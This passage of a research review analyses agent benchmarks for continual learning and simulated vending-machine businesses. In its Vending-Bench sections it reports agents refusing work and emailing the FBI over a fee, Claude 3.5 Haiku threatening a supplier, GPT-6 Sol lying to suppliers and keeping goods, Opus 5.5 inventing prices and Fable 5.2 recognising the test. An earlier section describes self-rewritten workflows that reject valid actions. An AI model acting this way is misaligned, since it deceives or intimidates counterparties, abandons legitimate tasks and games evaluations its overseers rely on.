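| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 24.2 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 28.3 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 31.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 12.1 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 18.7 |
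| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 19.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history had the highest overall gain, ahead of every dedicated memory system. ACE was the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run compared with $30.40 for Sonnet with full history, and gained about a third as much.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that dedicated memory brought no overall advantage. Mem0 and full history had practically the same gain when both used GPT-5.4, and Mem0 did better on the database task.

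Full history's lead also depends heavily on one task, in which the agent forecasts furniture sales at three stores but sees only one store's data each year. Full history with Sonnet had a normalised gain of 71% on this task, nearly half of its total across the six tasks. Without the sales task, full history would average 16.3%, compared with 15.8% for Mem0 and 15.6% for Claude Code.

A high gain does not guarantee good performance. The notepad with Sonnet gained 18.2%, but its normalised reward was only 3.5%. Normalised reward compares every system with GPT-5.4's result without memory, so it reflects ability as well as learning.

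The confidence intervals for gain leave out chance variation in the memoryless runs. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and their published error for gain is the same as for reward. The missing variation may be large. In a task about patient survival, the five systems that use GPT-5.4 had memoryless totals ranging from 0.38 to 1.38, although their harnesses may explain some of the difference. The notepad system had the highest of these baselines, which made its gain look especially poor. Leaving out this one task would raise its average gain from 7.8% to 19.0%.

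Short sequences may also favour keeping the full history. The tasks have 12 to 120 problems, so much of the record may still fit in the context. Memory systems should matter more when the record no longer fits, as in long simulations of running a business.

Snorkel AI, which helped build *Continual Learning Bench*, publishes a leaderboard that still lists the same 12 systems. Its aggregate scores differ somewhat from the paper's. Full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie at a gain of 24.1%, and the notepad with GPT-5.4 rises to 15.6%. The leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which appear on Snorkel AI's other leaderboards. It also has no human scores yet, so it is unclear how much a person would learn from the same sequences.

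### Early mistakes and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly kept relying on wrong early conclusions, even after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect, but they do not say how often this happened. They report total scores for the database task with the migration but no comparable run without it, so we don't know how much harm the migration caused. A system could earn the same total by learning the first database well and adapting badly to the migration, or by learning both databases moderately well.

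Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales task, one agent let two small changes in its overall score outweigh everything it had seen about long-term demand. It first decided that it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year for five years. After its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 frames to 580.

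Sometimes an agent had useful information but did not use it. The survival task asks for estimates for 36 groups of patients, using a series of studies that each measure different traits. In the 15th study, one agent found that its data lacked the traits that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had covered several of these traits, but the agent decided that the groups did not apply and gave all 28 the same three survival estimates. It scored 0.005, when the highest possible average was 0.162.

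Experience even reduced rewards in some cases. In the poker task, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies, and the opponent changes four times. Five of the 12 systems did worse with memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without memory, 115 with a notepad and 340 with its full history. Notes about one opponent may have misled the systems against the next, although chance also affects the results.

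### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

To find out whether agents mainly reuse old knowledge or adapt to new conditions, Asawa and colleagues divide each task at the points where its conditions change. Stability is the part of the gain that comes from the first problem under each set of conditions, when the agent has only its earlier experience. Plasticity is the part that comes from the later problems, when the agent also has some experience of the current conditions.

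If B is the set of first problems and $f_B$ is their share of the sequence, then

$$\hat g_{\text{stability}} = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_B^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

Plasticity has the same formula for the remaining problems, and the two parts add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose that without memory, an agent earns a reward of 0.2 on every database question. With memory, it earns 0.2 on question 1, 0.5 on question 21 and 0.6 on the others. The first problems are questions 1 and 21, so $f_B$ is 2/40, or 0.05, and their average reward with memory is 0.35. Stability is 0.05 × (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.9%. Plasticity is 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 47.5%.

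Stability is very small in this example, although the agent did much better on question 21 than it would have without memory. The formula gives that improvement little weight because there are only two first problems, and no agent can have useful experience on question 1. The split is therefore better for comparing systems on the same tasks than for deciding whether a system is more stable than it is plastic.

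By this measure, the notepad with Sonnet was the most stable, while full history and Claude Code tended to be the most plastic. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came after they had seen at least one problem under the current conditions. The scale of some published values is unclear. Asawa and colleagues report stability of 13.5% and 9% for two systems in a radio-monitoring task, but only three of the task's 90 problems are first problems, and these could contribute at most about 4% under the printed formula.

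Plasticity also partly measures the use of old knowledge. In the survival task, the agent that ignored earlier studies was on the third of four problems from one study, so its failure lowered plasticity even though its mistake was not using older evidence. A more direct test of retention would use questions after the migration whose answers depend only on parts of the database that stayed the same.

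### Professional tasks with five levels

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build on earlier work in realistic jobs. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. Levels it never reaches count as failures.

In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. At level 1, the agent lists later bug fixes that affect the team's chip. At level 2, it uses this list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, and at level 3 it adapts a fix to the old design. Level 4 is a security review. At level 5, the agent repeats earlier tests on an even older chip and writes a notice for customers.

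A separate grading agent checks each submission against an average of about 27 criteria, and the submission must meet all of them. Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and harness through every task under two sets of rules. In the first run, agents had one attempt per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could submit once more. The models' weights stayed fixed, but in both runs the harness could carry notes and skills from one task to the next.

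The table shows selected results in percent. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent passed all five levels in the second run.

| System | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, feedback and retry | All five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
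| Hermes-Agent with Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Hermes-Agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The median rise across all 17 systems was 5.3 points. Sonnet 5 benefited most, going from 8 finished tasks to 23. Qwen3.8-Max passed slightly more of the early levels but no more of the last two.

These models are newer than those in Continual Learning Bench, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because one measures improvement over a run without memory and the other measures the share of levels passed.

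### Whether a retry measures learning

An agent can do better on a second attempt without learning anything that lasts. It may succeed by luck, or it may use the feedback to repair one document and then make the same mistake at the next level. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures the combined effect of the feedback and the extra attempt.

Luck alone does not seem to explain most failures. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing any level it reaches. With one attempt per level, it would pass 28% of levels on average, because it cannot try the later levels after a failure. With a second, independent attempt at each failed level, its chance of passing any level it reaches would rise to 84%, and it would pass 61% of levels on average. GPT-5.6-Sol also passed 28% with one attempt, but only 33% with feedback and a retry. Many of its failures must have been beyond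 fixing by either the feedback or another attempt.

Some of the measured changes are noise. When agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro were allowed to retry, the share of first levels they passed fell slightly in both harnesses. An extra attempt cannot by itself lower that share, so the drop must have another cause, such as chance or less helpful notes from earlier tasks.

The grading agent may add more noise. In a validation sample, it agreed with human graders on 96.86% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge all 27 criteria correctly for about 42% of submissions. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases. A single error is enough to fail a submission that meets every criterion, but many errors would not change the result for a submission that fails anyway.

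Pass rates at successive levels are also hard to interpret. In the run with one attempt, Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels, then 62%, 76%, 67% and 80% of the levels it reached at each later stage. Later levels have more criteria, so the lack of a steady decline could mean that the agent was learning from its earlier work. But pass rates could also have held up because the agent reached the last level only in tasks that suited it.

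A memoryless run would help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues suggest resetting the harness before every task, with the same feedback and number of attempts. Comparing this with a normal run would show how much agents benefit from knowledge carried between tasks. An experimenter could measure learning within a task by starting an agent at level 3 with the files from levels 1 and 2 but no memory of producing them. The benchmark already allows this, and the comparison would be equivalent to the gain measure in Continual Learning Bench.

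The choice of harness affects performance. Zhao and colleagues tested six models in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and all six passed more levels with Hermes-Agent. In the second run, the average pass rate was 28.2% with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may be better at retaining experience, or it may just be better at using tools.

### Forgetting in agents that rewrite their own memory

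An agent with fixed weights can still lose an ability if it deletes a useful note or replaces a procedure that worked. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change their own memory, skills or workflow. It also tests changes to the weights, which caused forgetting similar to that in language models trained on successive tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from the memory experiment. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini built up notes on how to solve problems in probability, elementary algebra or number theory, using 30 problems for each set of notes. The agents then updated their notes using 30 geometry problems, and the researchers retested the agents on 200 problems from the original subject.

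Average accuracy on the old subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. New notes could replace the old ones or compete with them when the agent looked for relevant advice. In another version of the experiment, the harness protected notes that had repeatedly helped the agent, and accuracy fell only to 83.3%.

The loss is small, about 28 of 1,200 answers, and the experiment used a single random seed, so chance could account for it. The results also include no score for an agent with empty notes, so they do not show how much the notes had helped.

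In the skills experiment, the agents could store at most 30 procedures for solving maths problems. They learned from algebra problems, then geometry, then number theory. When the store was full, the ordinary method deleted the least-used procedures first. A protected version merged similar procedures to make room and kept those that had been useful before. After all three subjects, GPT-5 nano scored 84.3% on algebra with the ordinary method and 85.9% with the protected version. GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% and 84.4%.

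The workflow experiment used customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A workflow specifies the steps an agent takes and the prompts it uses at each step. A model started with a workflow that suited simple requests and repeatedly rewrote it to fix failures on complex ones. It often added checks, which could prevent errors in long tasks. But as the checks accumulated, the agent began to reject valid actions and give up on requests it could have handled.

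With GPT-5.1, the final workflow completed 41.8% of the simple tasks on average across the three companies, while a version that had to preserve the original goals and rules completed 52.8%. That version also completed more of the complex tasks (33.4% compared with 23.9%), so protecting old abilities did not prevent new learning. However, the difference on the simple tasks comes from only eight tasks out of 68, and for the airline from one out of 14.

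These skill and workflow scores compare two methods after all the changes. They support the claim that protection helps, but they do not measure how much either agent forgot, which would also require each agent's score before the changes.

Yu and colleagues explain all these losses with one formula. Let R be the agent's current state, g the gradient of its loss on new tasks, and H the curvature of its loss on old tasks. If R is already the best state for the old tasks, a small step of size η towards the new ones changes the old loss by about

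$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top H g.$$

The loss grows most when the new tasks require changes in directions to which the old tasks are sensitive. This describes weight updates reasonably well, but it assumes that the state can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Deleting a note or adding a step to a workflow is an abrupt change with no gradient, so the formula applies to memory and skills only as an analogy.

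The protection method may also be risky when the environment changes, because it favours notes with a long record of success. In the database task, a note about where to find electronics prices could be right for 20 questions and wrong from then on. The agent also judges for itself whether a note has helped, so the method could protect a plausible but mistaken note. Yu and colleagues could not observe either problem in their memory scores, because correct methods for solving maths problems do not go out of date. Combining their retests with a migration could show whether an agent keeps the notes that are still true and discards the rest.

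## Running a simulated shop with slow deliveries and limited cash

A shopkeeper who orders 60 cans of a drink has to pay for them, then wait for the delivery and for customers before finding out whether the order was a good one. In the database task of Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, an agent finds out after every question whether its answer was right. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language-model agents on a problem like the shopkeeper's, with each agent running one simulated vending machine for weeks or months of simulated time.

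### The shop and its rules

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning, so some runs cover many more days than others.

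The agent can send email, search the web, and check its bank balance and storage. It can't operate the machine directly, so it instructs a second model, the sub-agent, to stock it, set prices and collect cash, as a human worker might.

The agent's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent can save older information in a scratchpad, a set of labelled entries or a searchable database, none of which has a size limit.

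GPT-4o sets three hidden values for each product: its normal daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather. It raises sales for a good variety of products but lowers them for too many options, adds random noise, and limits sales to what the machine holds.

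### One order, from email to sale

A first order takes several days to produce any evidence:

1. On day 1, the agent looks up popular products and emails wholesalers to ask what they sell.
2. On day 2, it reads their replies, which GPT-4o writes using real information about each company. It emails an order with the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge.
3. A few days later, say on day 5, the goods reach the storage room and the agent gets an email.
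4. The agent tells the sub-agent to put them in the machine.
5. The simulation calculates the day's sales, and on day 6 the agent learns what customers bought.

The agent can see the effect of a new price the next morning, but the effect of a purchase takes much longer to appear. In the most successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull for $117 when it had 46 left and was selling six or seven a day. At that rate, the old cans would last a week and the new ones another nine days, so the agent would not know for about 16 days whether it had ordered too many.

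### Large profits and failed runs

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it by net worth, which was cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task ran the shop for five hours through a chat interface.

| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Lowest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
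| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 118 |

Few runs ended close to their model's average net worth. Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash made money in just one run and failed within days in the others.

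The human baseline is a single run, so it cannot show how much human results vary and is weak evidence about people in general. The runs also differed in length. The person made $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5 a day. On a rough estimate from the published averages, Sonnet made about $14 a day and o3-mini less than $4, so o3-mini made more than the person in total because it ran the shop for longer.

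Net worth also makes a failed business look better than it is. An agent that did nothing for 12 days would still have $476, which is equal to Sonnet's worst score and higher than the average scores of four of the models. A do-nothing agent would therefore be a useful baseline, like the frozen model in tests of adaptation.

### When the goods have not arrived yet

Many breakdowns began with a small mistake about timing. After an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock them. The goods often came later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours or checking the storage room again would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for other explanations.

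In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules and assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it treated the fee as a crime, emailed the FBI, and refused to do any more work. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up because it concluded that it was almost out of money, although it still had about half of its starting balance.

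Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, so it never found out that the goods had come. It accused the supplier of fraud and sent daily threats, later demanding $30,926.50 within one second. Haiku's mistake lasted because it had stopped checking, whereas a robot with a delayed sensor eventually gets the late reading.

Models sometimes recovered from these failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash did no useful work for hundreds of messages, then reread a delivery email and detected that the email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales.

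### Why a full context window was probably not the cause

Backlund and Petersson give several reasons to doubt that the agents failed because their histories had grown too long, even though language models often do worse with longer inputs. The agents never received more than 30,000 tokens of history, while the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit and stopped growing. Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, 24 days before its history reached the limit.

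GPT-4o mini also ran with context windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. Performance still declined over time with the smallest window, and the agents with more memory did worse. If losing old messages had been the main problem, a larger window should have helped. However, this comparison covers only one model, with five runs per setting, and the results varied widely between runs.

Backlund and Petersson also report a correlation of 0.167 between the day a model's window filled and the day its sales stopped, across nine models. The correlation is this low almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose window took 111 days to fill although its sales stopped after 25. Without that model, the correlation in the published figures is 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full windows cause failure, because a model that does less each day will usually take longer both to fill its window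 and to make a serious mistake. The timing of the failures is better evidence, and it rules out growing input as the only cause, though some agents may have lost track of orders after the details left their windows.

### Separating delay from shortage of cash

A delivery delay ties up money. Suppose a shop spends $20 a day on stock and gets the money back five days later. It then always has about $100 tied up in stock. An agent with $500 can afford that, but an agent with $100 has nothing left for the daily fee. Shortening the delay to one day would help the second agent about as much as giving it another $80. If the second agent fails, the result alone can't show whether the delay or the lack of cash was responsible.

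Backlund and Petersson varied the starting cash and the daily fee separately, again with GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, agents sold far fewer items. With $2,500, they sold slightly more, but the runs varied too much for a clear conclusion. With a $5 daily fee, every run ended within 100 days, about as long as $500 would last an agent with no sales. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because agents often just skipped to the next day.

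The study did not vary the delivery time. To measure its effect, an experimenter could compare immediate delivery with delays of three and ten days while keeping the cash and fee the same. Repeating the comparison with plenty of cash would show how much of the harm came from money tied up in stock. A third test could keep the three-day delay but deliver the goods before the agent's morning check. If the breakdowns disappeared, the cause would be the agent's mistaken expectation about when goods arrive, not the wait itself.

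Experiments need to control for the length of a run, because longer runs give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. An experimenter could copy a healthy business on day 100 and give the copy to a new agent with a short summary of the accounts. If the original agent then failed more often, its long history would be a likely cause.

### A full year with unreliable suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the original test's $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but runs for a full simulated year. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. It is scored on its final bank balance, so unsold stock adds nothing to the score. In the original test, only one run ended with more than $500 in cash, and in the run with the highest net worth, the agent had put its money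 into a growing stock of goods.

In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. The latest scores come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report published in mid-November. The table combines results from all three sources and leaves out some models.

| Model | Average final balance | Published margin |
|---|---|---|
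| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November, but the same score would have ranked sixth in late September. Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5, though that difference is within the margin published for Opus 5 alone.

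The early kind of breakdown seems rare among the best models. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices through negotiation or better suppliers. They can still lose money through other mistakes. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' account of GPT-5.1 paying a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, whereas the original agents sometimes accused honest suppliers of cheating.

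These results cannot show how much harm late deliveries do. *Vending-Bench 2* changed the suppliers, refunds, tools, scoring and run length all at once, and its leaderboard compares models under only one set of conditions. Any difference from the original scores would reflect all these changes as well as several generations of progress in the models.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a larger shop and includes a better control. One agent manages 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, offices and commercial sites for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Demand is based on sales records from 99 real machines, but the effects of price and weather are assumptions.

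Suppliers promise delivery to a shared warehouse in three days. The agent then has to send someone to stock each machine, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Late restocking also lowers demand for products still available, because a product's attractiveness is proportional to the square root of the share of the machine that is full. Each item is about 29% less attractive in a half-full machine than in a full one.

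Cash is a much weaker limit in *AutoVend* than in *Vending-Bench* because the balance can go below zero without incurring interest, and the run continues. *AutoVend* is therefore closer to a test of delay and operating costs without a shortage of money.

The control is a program that follows standard inventory rules. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, accounts for deliveries already on the way, and restocks each site weekly. It faces the same delays and costs as the agents, so if an agent does worse, the reason is poor management rather than an impossible task. The table gives averages over three runs per model.

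| System | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Shelf space filled | Asset growth per dollar of model fees (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 88.9% | 1,117 |
| Inventory program | 211.0 | – | 64.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 60.7% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 82.4% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 32.5% | 3,235 |
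| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 42.3% | 1,920 |

All 15 runs made a profit, but only the GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the inventory program. All the model runs used the same simulated world, but the choice of world probably does not explain the large gaps, because the program's result varied by only about 1% across three worlds.

Poor coordination caused much of the loss. Sonnet 5.5 wasted little stock, but its machines were completely empty on 25% of site-days, sometimes while the missing products were in the warehouse. In one DeepSeek run, the agent paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had made 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit.

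On day 170 of a run with Kimi K3, a newer model, the agent tried to make 49 transfers to machines. The simulator rejected them all because the warehouse did not have enough of the right products. With an order still on its way, the agent ended the day and waited for it, which the failing agents in *Vending-Bench* had not done. This one case does not show that newer models always recover.

Shi and colleagues say they examine performance at different operating scales, but all their reported results come from the same 20-machine network. Comparing these scores with those for a single machine would not isolate the effect of scale, because costs, demand and cash rules also differ. A better test would run the same model with one, five and 20 machines, with cash scaled in proportion.

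### Whether a higher balance shows learning

A balance can rise all year even if the agent learns nothing after the first day. An agent that made $30 every day would finish the year with 500 + 365 × 30 = $11,450, slightly more than Opus 5 averaged. Learning should raise daily profit, even after accounting for the season and for earlier profits that let the agent buy more stock. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that republishes the leaderboard, describes the test as measuring reliability over long periods, which fits the evidence better than calling it a test of learning.

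The runs show isolated signs of learning. In its best original run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern built into the simulation that the human participant had missed. But Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad and never read them again.

*AutoVend*, by Shi and colleagues, provides a more systematic test by comparing asset growth on days 16 to 45 with growth on days 136 to 165. Daily growth fell in 13 of the 15 runs, and the average fell for all five models. Some agents improved their pricing or wasted less, but higher costs could offset the benefit. For instance, DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but extra spending on storage and visits used up most of the gain.

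This doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. The first period was in January and February and the second in May and June, so demand may have differed. The comparison also leaves out the first 15 days, when an agent knows least and may learn fastest. GLM-5.3-Flash provides more direct evidence of a failure to learn. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left, then corrected the mistake. It made the same four requests on day 168 and had to correct them again.

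A model may also know the rules before the run starts. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. This knowledge could let an agent set good prices without learning them from customers, but Fable 5.2 still did poorly. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods, although Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution.

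The balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for. Opus 5.5 made up lower prices from a previous supplier when negotiating with a new one. These tactics can raise the balance even if the agent has learned nothing about its customers.

The gain measure from Continual Learning Bench could separate learning from ability, but a shop can't restart before every decision. An experimenter could instead copy the simulation on day 90. The original agent would continue in one copy. In the other, a new agent running the same model would start with the same cash, stock and prices, but no notes or history. The difference in profit over the next month would measure the value of what the original agent remembered. This difference would probably understate learning, because the new agent would inherit well-chosen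 products and prices. In *AutoVend*, the new agent could also search the old sales records, so the experimenter would have to decide whether those records count as the original agent's memory.
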